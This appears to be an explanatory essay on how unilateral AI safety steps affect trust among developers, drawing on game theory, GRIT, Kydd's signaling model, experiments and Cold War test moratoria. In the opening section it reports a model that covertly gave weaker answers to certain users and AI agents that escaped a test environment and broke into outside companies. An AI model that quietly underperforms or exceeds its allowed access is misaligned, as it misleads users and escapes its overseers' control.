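# Unilateral safety action and trust in AI coordination

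## What acting alone on safety means, and why it affects trust

Companies and governments sometimes take AI safety measures alone, before their rivals have agreed to anything. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, did so on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, which quietly gave weaker answers to anyone who seemed to be using it for cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page technical document, and argued that the limit kept it from speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers, developers and policy experts objected within hours. The company apologised the next day and said it would keep the limit but make it visible to users.

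Anthropic presented the measure as a precaution, but many of the people it affected saw it as a move against competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that it strengthened the case that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Anyone who comes to believe that will be harder to recruit for the next safety measure, even if it requires everyone to take part.

Unilateral safety action is a step that one developer or state takes to reduce a shared danger without the prior agreement of the others it affects. Often the realistic alternative is that nobody acts, rather than that everyone acts together.

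Trust here means one party's estimate of how likely another is to cooperate if the first party does, following *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). In that paper, a company cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if it competes hard on everything else. Trusting a rival in this sense is different from liking or admiring it, and a developer can do one without the other.

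### Four kinds of step

An actor can restrain itself by pausing its work or withholding a finished product, and it bears most of the burden of doing so. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused its model training in 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies. Anthropic at first judged models of Fable 5's class, which it calls Mythos, too dangerous to release. The release came once the company felt more confident in its guardrails, according to its head of product management, quoted in Fortune (2026).

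A developer can also open itself to inspection without necessarily slowing anything down. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recommended that developers open individual systems to greater outside scrutiny, provided they could protect security and intellectual property. Inspection lets others know more about the developer and therefore better predict what it will do.

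An actor that controls something others need can also impose a rule on them. Governments do this with export controls, which limit the sale or supply of listed goods, services or technology abroad. The limit in Fable 5 worked the same way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried.

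Finally, an actor can try to stop others by force or sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, considers a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It cites a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A state that attacks a rival's laboratory may sincerely think of this as a safety measure, but the rival is unlikely to see it that way.

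A rule can come close to sabotage, as Fable 5 showed. If a model openly refuses a request, the customer can look elsewhere, but a customer who mistakes a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best may build on it. Ball called the policy "secret sabotage".

### When trust decides the outcome

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and carrying on. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first in each cell.

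| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both restrain. But A gets nothing from restraint if B carries on, so A's choice depends on the probability *p* that B will restrain. Restraint gives A 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. Carrying on gives A 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed two-thirds. If each developer thinks the other is 60 percent likely to restrain, both carry on and get 2, although both would have preferred 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game (also a stag hunt or trust dilemma), in which each side prefers to cooperate, but only if it is confident enough that the other will.

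Askell and colleagues state the condition in general form, which shows that low trust is only one reason it can fail. A needs less trust if the gains from joint restraint are larger or the losses from restraining alone are smaller. If A earned 1 instead of 0 when it restrained alone, the threshold would drop from two-thirds to one-half.

If the 3 becomes a 5, a developer who continues while the other restrains gets more than it would if both restrained. If B restrains, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by restraining. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by restraining. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B, so both continue and get 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not help, because A would continue even if it were certain that B would restrain. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 1 for taking advantage, together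 with a way to verify what each developer is doing. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition can also help, because the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game when the same parties meet again and again.

In the table, both developers choose at once, while a developer that acts unilaterally moves first, and others can see what it does. This helps a great deal in the assurance game, because once B sees A show restraint, B will follow, getting 4 instead of the 3 it would get for taking advantage. But A cannot observe whether B's reward for taking advantage is 3 or 5, so trust becomes a belief about which game B is playing. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes a similar definition from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which trust is the belief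 that the other side is willing to reciprocate cooperation and mistrust is the belief that it prefers to exploit it.

People disagree about which game describes AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the prisoner's dilemma in July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any single lab from slowing down alone. But that is true in both games, because a developer who holds back alone gets 0 in either one. The games differ in whether a lab would keep going if it were certain that all its rivals had stopped, and the petition does not settle that.

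Katzke and Futerman think that states would stop. They argue that if building superintelligence carries a real chance of war, loss of control of the system or political upheaval at home, the United States and China would each prefer that nobody build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

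In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that whether states race or pause depends on how bad a loss of control would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. When two states are nearly level and fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race, and no reassurance would stop them. As the fear of catastrophe grows, they reach a point where both prefer a joint pause but each worries that the other will cheat, and this is where trust matters most. In another case, which neither version of the table captures, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees its chance and races. The model has only two states and sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, so its exact boundaries deserve little weight.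 It is more useful for showing that governments act on the danger they perceive.

If developers perceive little danger, they may have no reason to coordinate on safety. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn more in each round than two who both develop safely (2 versus 1). Over the whole race, two players do better by both developing safely only if the maximum risk a player can accumulate exceeds about 13 percent.

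### How acting alone can lower trust

The most obvious way to lose trust is to promise restraint and then go back on it. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a public promise to cooperate as a relatively weak commitment device, which binds because the speaker would lose credibility by breaking it. A conditional commitment, which takes effect or lapses depending on what others do or what a system can do, adds the risk that people will disagree about whether the condition holds. In 2018, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Rivals could argue for a long time over which projects qualify. Where the terms are unclear, a company may believe it has kept its word while others conclude that it has not. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company withdrew in 2026,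 would raise the same difficulty.

Others may also suspect a selfish motive, because safety measures often suit the business of whoever takes them. After Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused it of marketing through fear, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs a competitor, so his accusation is weak evidence about Anthropic, but it shows how easily a warning can be mistaken for advertising. One way to answer such suspicion is a "costly signal", an act that sacrifices too much for someone with bad intentions to imitate. The Fable 5 limit was a poor example because, by Anthropic's own estimate, it affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, and it hampered other people's frontier research but not Anthropic's. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public just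 over a week earlier.

A rule can also reduce trust simply because its author never consulted the people it affects. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, was appalled to lose access to the best model for that work "in an under the table fashion". Anthropic's correction addressed the secrecy but not the lack of consultation, and people who learn of one rule after the fact have reason to expect to learn of the next one the same way.

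Exploitation also damages the trust of the actor who goes first. If it restrains itself and nobody follows, it becomes unwilling to try again. In *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, Sturm and Weimann (2004) had 120 economics students play countries that shared a pollution problem, in groups of five, for ten rounds. In half of the groups, one country chose its cut first and the other four saw it before choosing theirs. The leaders mostly began near the level best for the group, but few followers responded in kind and the majority took advantage. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to lead by example, but distrust of the leader may not have been the cause. Even if every other country had cut by the ideal amount, a follower could have raised its profit by 16 to 19 percent by cutting less, so the followers faced something like a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters had explained these incentives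 beforehand.

A loss of trust can lead to further losses. Askell and colleagues reason that if one company visibly trusts another less, the other should trust it less in return, so a little forgiveness can be good strategy because it keeps one mistake or misreading from starting a spiral. Trust can also build through the same mechanism. Charles Osgood's plan for lowering tension, GRIT, relies on this. One side makes a series of small, announced, unilateral concessions that invite the other to respond.

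### Losing a lead or a bargaining position

A developer that pauses may lose its technical lead even if its rivals are convinced that it is sincere. How much it loses is uncertain, because companies that enter a market later can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its errors, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent in AI. A lost lead can still affect later cooperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that the players who fell behind were the ones drawn to unsafe development, and if a company cuts corners to catch up after a pause, its rivals may doubt that the pause was sincere.

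Bargaining power can also shrink without any loss of trust. The standard result comes from a 1991 model by the economist Hoel, in which one country cuts a shared pollutant by more than its own interest requires. In Sturm and Weimann's version, with five countries, the leader raises its cut from 30 units to 40, each of the other four lowers its own from 47 to 46, and the total rises from 218 to 224. The others would do this even if they fully trusted the leader. Hoel found that if the countries then negotiate a treaty, the early cut weakens the leader's position, and the total reduction ends up smaller than if it had waited. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter feared something similar for the United States after it banned certain aerosol sprays, which they thought had given other countries a "free ride".

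Hoel's result assumes that every country knows how much pollution harms the others. Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, drop that assumption and get the opposite result. When other countries cannot see how badly pollution hurts a country, an early and expensive cut persuades them that the harm is serious, and they agree to cut more themselves. But Brandt and Nannerup analyse only countries that gain from looking badly affected, and concede that some would rather look unaffected. An early move may therefore strengthen or weaken a negotiator, depending partly on what the other side already knows.

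### Telling lost trust from other causes

These outcomes look much alike from outside because in each, one party moves first and the others do not follow. Showing that lost trust was the reason requires evidence of what the others were doing beforehand, since a rival that had already decided to race cannot have changed course out of disappointment. It also requires evidence of whether they then matched the step, ignored it, retaliated or left the talks.

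Their statements are also useful, if read with some caution. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* notes that leaders often encourage distrust of a foreign enemy to legitimise their rule at home, so a public accusation of bad faith may be meant for a domestic audience. It also notes that distrust can lead policy-makers to dismiss cooperative signals from the other side, so a cold reply to a concession may reflect decades-old suspicion rather than the concession itself.

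Other explanations also need to be ruled out, including commercial pressure, domestic politics, a change in the technology, and failure to notice. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) distinguishes doubt about an opponent's aims from error about its actions. Better verification can correct a rival's error about whether a laboratory has stopped training, but it helps much less if the rival can see that training has stopped and thinks the halt is a trick.

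By these tests, the Fable 5 episode is suggestive at most. Some of the critics already objected to Anthropic's closed models, and users had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to its coding tool, so some of the anger predated the policy. The criticism from AI safety experts who usually side with the company is better evidence that the policy itself reduced trust in Anthropic. But they were posting on social media within a day of the release, and none of them had yet had to decide whether to work with Anthropic on anything.

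## How a one-sided concession can build trust: the theory and the experiments

The theory of how a unilateral step can raise trust comes mostly from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each tended to assume the worst of the other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a plan to undo this distrust, called GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction). He described it as an arms race in reverse.

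### Osgood's rules

Osgood thought the two governments were stuck, each doing nothing and trying to make the other concede first. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the American Northwest, printed his ground rules for ending the stalemate.

The side that goes first announces each step publicly before taking it, and presents it as part of a deliberate policy of lowering tension. Otherwise the other side may attribute the step to a budget cut or a technical problem. Anthropic broke this rule with the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5. But the other side should not be able to predict where or when a step will come before it is announced. If it could, it might demand the concession and then take credit for extracting it.

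In the announcement, the initiator explicitly invites the other side to respond, but it takes the step on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything. If it waited for a promise, it would be negotiating again. Because the invitation is not a demand, the other government can choose its own response, perhaps a concession that would meet less opposition at home, without appearing to give in to an ultimatum.

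Osgood also wanted the steps to be easy to check, since a suspicious opponent will give little credit for a change it cannot see. He wanted them to span science, culture, trade, law and politics as well as weapons, because a government that gave up only one kind of weapon might just have stopped needing it.

The initiator keeps enough strength to retaliate. According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger security, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary takes advantage, the initiator can reverse the step without losing much. Sarah Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear arms control, notes that Osgood emphasized protecting the initiator much more when he restated his criteria in 1980.

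The next step can be bigger and riskier if the other side responds. Otherwise, the initiator keeps taking small steps for a considerable time, even when tension is rising elsewhere. Elected governments may find this rule the hardest to follow, because their opponents at home can point to every unanswered concession. The best-known attempt at something like GRIT, President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, led to a treaty within months.

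Bidgood also reports the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that GRIT does not ensure that a partner who has matched the small steps will prove trustworthy on the large ones, where there is more to gain by cheating. A partner who plans to cheat on something important has a good reason to behave well until then.

### When a concession is informative

Andrew Kydd worked out when a concession overcomes this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). His central result is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Untrustworthy parties are likely to be less willing because they have more to lose from restraint. Either kind of party loses if it restrains itself and the other side exploits this, but an untrustworthy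 party also gives up the chance to exploit the other side.

In Kydd's model, two parties meet twice. Each knows whether it is trustworthy but can only estimate whether the other is. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present the model with the following payoffs for the second meeting.

| What happens | A trustworthy party gets | An untrustworthy party gets |
|---|---|---|
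| Both restrain themselves | 2 | 1 |
| It carries on while the other restrains itself | 1 | 2 |
| Both carry on | 0 | 0 |
| It restrains itself while the other carries on | −1 | −1 |

With these payoffs, a trustworthy party will restrain itself in a single meeting only if its trust in the other party is above one-half. If that trust were only one-third, neither party would restrain itself.

Suppose the parties also have an earlier meeting, in which every payoff is multiplied by *s*, the size of the stakes, and each party treats restraint as proof of good faith. A trustworthy party that restrains itself has a one-in-three chance of meeting another like it, in which case it gets 2*s* now and 2 later. Otherwise it loses *s* now and gets nothing later. Its average payoff is (2*s* + 2)/3 − 2*s*/3, which is 2/3 whatever the stakes. If it carries on, it has a one-in-three chance of getting *s*,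 and nobody trusts it afterwards, so its average payoff is *s*/3. It should therefore restrain itself as long as *s* is below 2.

An untrustworthy party has a one-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy one. If it carries on, it gets 2*s* when that happens and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2*s*/3. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it gets *s* now and another 2 later when it exploits a trustworthy partner, but it loses *s* when the other party is untrustworthy. That averages (2 − *s*)/3, so pretending is worth it only when *s* is below 2/3.

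If the early stakes are between two-thirds and two times the size of the later ones, only a trustworthy party will restrain itself. If they are smaller than that, Wheeler's objection holds, because untrustworthy parties will also restrain themselves while they wait for the larger stakes. If they are larger, even a trustworthy party will not take the risk.

The less trust there is, the smaller and more precise the concession has to be. If trust is one in ten, the stakes must lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd concluded that a suitable concession always exists, so states that want only security can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. In practice, a government does not know its rival's payoffs that precisely. The conclusion also depends on how much a cheat can win. If an untrustworthy party stood to gain 3 instead of 2 from exploiting its partner at the second meeting, then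 at one-in-ten trust it would pretend to be trustworthy at any stakes up to about 0.27. A trustworthy party would risk no more than 0.25, so no concession would distinguish the two. This is worrying for AI if developers believe that the winner of the race will gain something enormous.

### How much one act should change trust

Few real concessions perfectly separate trustworthy from untrustworthy parties. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a concession should change trust. In an illustrative case, trust starts at 0.5, as if 100 of 200 possible rivals were trustworthy. One rival then makes a concession that 90 percent of trustworthy rivals and 30 percent of untrustworthy ones would make. Since 90 trustworthy and 30 untrustworthy rivals would make it, trust rises to 90 out of 120, or 0.75, which is above the two-thirds that a developer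 needed in the assurance game between A and B.

Then the same rival breaks a pledge. If 40 percent of trustworthy rivals and 90 percent of untrustworthy ones would have done so, that leaves 36 trustworthy rivals and 27 untrustworthy ones. Trust falls to 36 out of 63, or about 0.57. This is still higher than its starting level but back below the threshold, so a developer that had been cooperating would stop.

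How much a concession raises trust depends on how much more likely trustworthy parties are to make it than untrustworthy ones. If 80 percent of untrustworthy parties would have made the same concession, trust would have risen only to 0.53. The same reasoning applies to a broken pledge. The 40 percent figure allows for good reasons to break a promise, such as a change in the technology. If only 5 percent of trustworthy parties would break this one, perhaps because they had called it unconditional, the breach would reduce trust from 0.75 to about 0.14. A developer that seeks credit for a firm promise therefore stands to lose more trust by breaking it.

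The same arithmetic shows why Osgood wanted a series of steps. If trust starts at 0.2, the concession in the example raises it only to 0.43, and a cautious rival still does nothing. A second, equally informative concession raises it to 0.69. But the second has to be a new test, because repeating a gesture that turned out to require little sacrifice gives observers little reason to change their minds. This is another argument for varying the steps.

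### Laboratory tests

Psychologists have tested GRIT mainly by asking volunteers to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner whose moves the experimenters scripted. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test in 1968. In a 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, Svenn Lindskold found that the research broadly supported Osgood.

In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against one of four scripts. The GRIT script opened with a general statement of intent, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when the players exploited it. The second script made deceptive announcements. The third played tit-for-tat, copying the player's last move without announcing anything, and the fourth cooperated half the time. GRIT produced the most cooperation from both groups and individuals.

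Tit-for-tat also reciprocates but did worse than GRIT, which suggests that stating one's intentions helps. The deceptive script's results show that announcements alone are not enough. But the GRIT script combined several of Osgood's rules, so the comparison cannot show which of them produced its advantage. In the last ten rounds, all four scripts cooperated every time without announcing anything, and by the end GRIT's advantage had disappeared. GRIT may have won people over sooner without having any lasting effect.

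An initiator in real life is more exposed than a player who chooses at the same moment as the partner. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested the effect of timing with 96 people, who chose before, after or at the same time as a scripted partner. Those who chose after the partner could see it cooperate and then exploit it. When the partner cooperated at random half the time, these players cooperated less than the others. The GRIT script raised cooperation in all three arrangements, and this time the improvement lasted into the final ten rounds, when the partner no longer punished anyone.

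This is more encouraging than Sturm and Weimann's pollution experiment, in which most followers took advantage of a country that cut first. Each leader there had four followers and could set an example, but abandoning its cuts would have hurt the one follower who had matched them as well as the three who had not. Lindskold's partner faced one person at a time and could respond to that person directly. An AI company with several rivals is closer to the position of Sturm and Weimann's leaders.

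*Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) used a more realistic game, in which players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons, refuse an inspection, or launch a surprise attack. When two volunteers played each other, some used inspections to deceive, and some attacked out of fear when they had virtually no chance of success. Players moved markedly towards disarmament when their partner was scripted either to be conciliatory or to match whatever they did. Because plain matching also worked well here, the experiment supports reciprocity in general more than GRIT in particular.

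In all these studies one side followed a script, but a real government or company might become too afraid to follow through. Santa Barbara (1972) studied pairs of real players in a variety of games. The pairs that reached a high level of cooperation had used cautious trust, mixing cooperative signals with firmness. This is close to what Osgood recommended, but the strategy may not have caused the cooperation, because players already inclined to cooperate may also be better at signaling.

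Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model directly, with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, and 8,046 observations. In each game the computer paired two people and gave each the incentives of a trustworthy or an untrustworthy party. Players knew the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds depending on the game. The early stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the size of the later ones. After the first round, players guessed whether their partner was trustworthy and earned 50 cents if they were right.

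The results matched Kydd's prediction. Trustworthy players accounted for less than 60 percent of the restraint in the first round when the stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Seeing restraint also raised players' trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

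But they cooperated far less than Kydd's model predicted. Across all levels of trust, just over 40 percent of trustworthy pairs cooperated at the best stakes. Even with trust at two-thirds, the figure never rose above 54 percent. With trust at one-third, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict at stakes where the model leaves room for reassurance. Initial distrust, which Kydd thought they could overcome by choosing smaller stakes, was a serious obstacle.

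Part of the trouble was excessive pessimism. When trustworthy players should have shown restraint in the first round, they failed to 43 percent of the time, which cost them money. In one such situation, restraint was worth 91 cents on average and carrying on 65. The players who failed to show restraint were also worse at judging others. When they saw a partner show restraint, their trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among players who had shown restraint themselves, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent. The rivals a developer most needs to persuade may therefore be the least likely to believe that its concession is sincere, even when it is.

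It is hard to know how far these results apply to governments and companies. The students played for about a dollar, and they knew their payoffs and the odds that a partner was trustworthy, which no government knows. Each student also decided alone, whereas a concession from a state or a company needs the support of boards, legislatures or generals. Yoder and Haynes reply that inexperienced players should, if anything, make the predicted pattern harder to find, so finding it is good evidence that the mechanism is real. They are less sure that the low rates of cooperation would hold outside the lab, because experienced officials might cooperate more. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which concessions work best than to how often concessions work.

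### Evidence from diplomacy

Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman looked for reciprocity in the real behaviour of the United States, the Soviet Union and China in *Three-Way Street* (1990). They used event data, which researchers compile by taking governments' words and actions towards each other from news reports and scoring each one from hostile to cooperative. They tested whether one government's behaviour helped predict another's, after allowing for the second government's own past behaviour. They found that the three tended to reciprocate, although each was also strongly inclined to carry on as before. A sustained initiative is therefore more promising than a single gesture, as Osgood had thought, because a rival that is slow to change may not have responded by the time a brief initiative ends.

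Event data have their own weaknesses. They leave out whatever governments kept secret, including some of the concessions most likely to build trust. They put a trade deal and a troop withdrawal on the same scale. Two governments may also become friendlier at the same time because both are responding to something else, such as a threat from the third. Most importantly, the scores don't show why governments acted as they did. A government that matches a concession may have begun to trust the other side, or it may only fear losing the concession if it doesn't respond.

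Kydd examined motives more closely through a single case, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. One case can show how Kydd's mechanism might work outside a laboratory, but not how often it does.

### Whether preparing to retaliate undermines trust

Osgood's initiator keeps the means to retaliate, and Lindskold's scripted partner sometimes did retaliate. In *Trust and Contingency Plans*, the philosopher Lee-Ann Chae argues that a plan to punish any betrayal can damage the trust it was meant to protect. In one of her examples, Andy, who is always late, promises his friend Abby that he will be on time for dinner. Abby smiles and says that if he is late, he is paying. Andy is hurt, and Chae thinks he is entitled to be, because Abby has treated his promise as one more piece of evidence for predicting what he will do.

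In another example, Bianca asks her fiancé Ben to sign an agreement to pay her a million dollars if he is unfaithful. Like Abby, she has declined to take a promise at face value, and she may also have arranged to profit at his expense if the marriage fails. In Chae's view, Abby and Bianca damage the relationships they wanted as soon as they make these plans, even if Andy is punctual and Ben is faithful.

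Chae applies her argument to strangers as well as to friends and spouses. She thinks that citizens who carry guns to deter attackers come to see the people around them as potential threats, and that this wears away the trust on which civil society depends, even if nobody fires a shot. Something similar could happen between rival AI companies, even though their trust is an estimate of what the other will do, which is the attitude Chae objects to in Abby. A developer with a plan to disable a rival's systems if the rival breaks its word may start to see every new data centre as a sign of betrayal.

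A better answer is that Chae's examples all begin with something worth protecting, either a promise or a society in which most people already trust one another, while GRIT is meant for rivals who have neither. The initiator asks for no promise, so keeping its defences does not mean doubting anybody's word. Chae also allows that in new or particularly risky situations, thinking about whether a friend will let you down can be consistent with trust. In the experiments, GRIT scripts that included a limited readiness to retaliate did better than the alternatives, so there is no sign that this readiness puts people off.

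Her argument is more persuasive once the parties have made promises, and it also applies to how they should prepare for a broken one. She finds much less wrong with a couple who work out together how they would divide their property if they divorced. By the same reasoning, a penalty that developers draft together and that binds them all should do less harm than one that a single company devises for a particular rival. Askell and colleagues raise a related worry about their own method, which assumes for the sake of analysis that companies care only about profit. They warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

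### Early applications to AI

In 2019, Askell and colleagues named five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. ChatGPT was still three years away, and few people outside the industry were thinking about a race between AI companies. OpenAI, where the researchers worked or had published the paper, illustrated the factors with examples mostly from other industries. Four of the factors correspond to the payoffs in the game between developers A and B, and the fifth is trust.

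| Factor | What it changes in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The probability that the other restrains itself | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | The 4 that each gets if both restrain themselves | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to compare methods |
| Low exposure | The 0 for restraint that the other does not match | Electronics makers that ignored the EU's ban on lead solder could not sell there, so they did little harm to those that complied |
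| Low advantage | The 3 for carrying on while the other restrains itself | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they do not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | The 2 that each gets if both carry on | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up a body to evaluate its own plants |

Raising the 0 to 1 lowers the trust a developer needs from two-thirds to one-half, and so does a helpful one-point change in any of the other three payoffs.

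Some unilateral steps can help even when nobody trusts the company that takes them. If a developer publishes a cheap way to make models safer, its rivals have less to gain by skipping the precaution. If it publishes reproducible evidence of a danger, rivals may come to see racing as a worse option, whatever they think of the developer. A pause depends much more on trust. It leaves the developer fully exposed if rivals carry on, and it influences them mainly by changing what they believe about the developer.

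*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, uses the theory of costly signals to examine what makes a signal about AI believable. The paper, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts signals by when the sender bears the cost. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment, which is costly only if it breaks its word. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building expensive testing facilities. It can take on costs over time by submitting to continuing verification. Or it can bear an upfront cost that it may later recover, as when it invests in models whose workings people can understand.

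By Kydd's standard, some of these are more convincing than others. A public commitment is easy to make, so it reveals little unless others can detect a breach and will punish the company for it. An investment that the company expects to recover is also weak evidence, because a competitor with no interest in safety might make it to improve its product. Continuing verification is harder to fake, but observers have to keep checking that the company is still doing it.

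Imbrie and his co-authors took their main commercial example from Anthropic, which held back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable. They saw this as a costly signal of restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. By contrast, they thought the long account of GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published alongside that model did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it.

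Anthropic's delay was expensive, but a company that was simply not ready to serve millions of customers would also have waited, so it is hard to say how much trust the delay deserved. The delay also departed from Osgood's rules because Anthropic did not explain it publicly until 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, and competitors could not have responded to a concession they did not know about.

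## Nuclear test moratoria, 1958 to 1996

During the Cold War, governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons announced it publicly, so their rivals had to decide how to respond. Three times between 1958 and 1987, at least one government tried to end testing by declaring a moratorium, or temporary halt, before anyone had signed a treaty. The first moratorium collapsed after nearly three years. The second came eight weeks before a treaty, and the United States refused to join the third.

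### How the first moratorium began

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Fallout from one American test in 1954 contributed to the death of a Japanese fisherman, and protest against testing spread around the world. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests and called on the other two countries to do the same.

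At first neither Western power stopped testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that the United States set off more than thirty explosions between late April and late July. He accused the Western powers of using the Soviet halt to gain a military advantage, in answers to the newspaper *Pravda* that the Soviet mission to the United Nations forwarded in Arkadev's *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958). The Soviet decree had reserved the right to resume testing if others continued, and he now declared his country free to do so.

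President Eisenhower had his own reasons for wanting a halt. In 1954 he told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". By 1958 his scientific advisers were telling him a ban would preserve an American lead in nearly every class of weapon. That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks if the Soviet Union did the same.

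Khrushchev agreed to start talks on October 31 but dismissed the offer of a one-year halt, because preparing the next series of tests took exactly a year. He thought the negotiators could finish in two or three weeks, but they were still talking in 1962.

All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October. The Soviet Union tested again on November 1 and 3, after the talks had begun. The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, later called this a "flagrant breach of faith" in his *Statement by the Prime Minister*. The charge is debatable, because Khrushchev's answers to *Pravda* had accepted the date for the talks without promising to stop testing on it. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests had relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would hold off testing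 for the time being. The Soviet tests stopped, and the moratorium survived because the United States had not retaliated for a violation.

An honest mistake did more damage. In January 1959, the United States told the Soviet delegation that new data made underground explosions much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned his colleagues that this reversal "will appear to the Soviets as a breach of faith". The Soviet delegation called it a diversion. According to Burr and Montford, the new estimate was wrong because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. The Soviets had no way to tell whether the American claim was sincere or a pretext.

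By the end of 1959, the two governments were observing moratoria on different terms. In August, the Soviet Union pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, as The Press reported in *Atom Tests* (1959). In December, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any tests in advance.

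It was also unclear which countries the condition covered. France, an American ally, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. In May 1961 the Soviet Union threatened to resume testing if France continued, and France held no more tests that summer. The Soviet Union could argue that a Western power had broken the condition, and the United States could answer that a country testing for the first time was not resuming tests.

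### The collapse of 1961

On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on September 1. President Kennedy told Americans in *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962) that the Soviets had held more than 40 tests in about two months, including one of 58 megatons. On September 5, 1961, Kennedy had ordered U.S. underground tests to resume, but he waited until April 1962 to resume atmospheric ones. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in total in 1961 and 1962.

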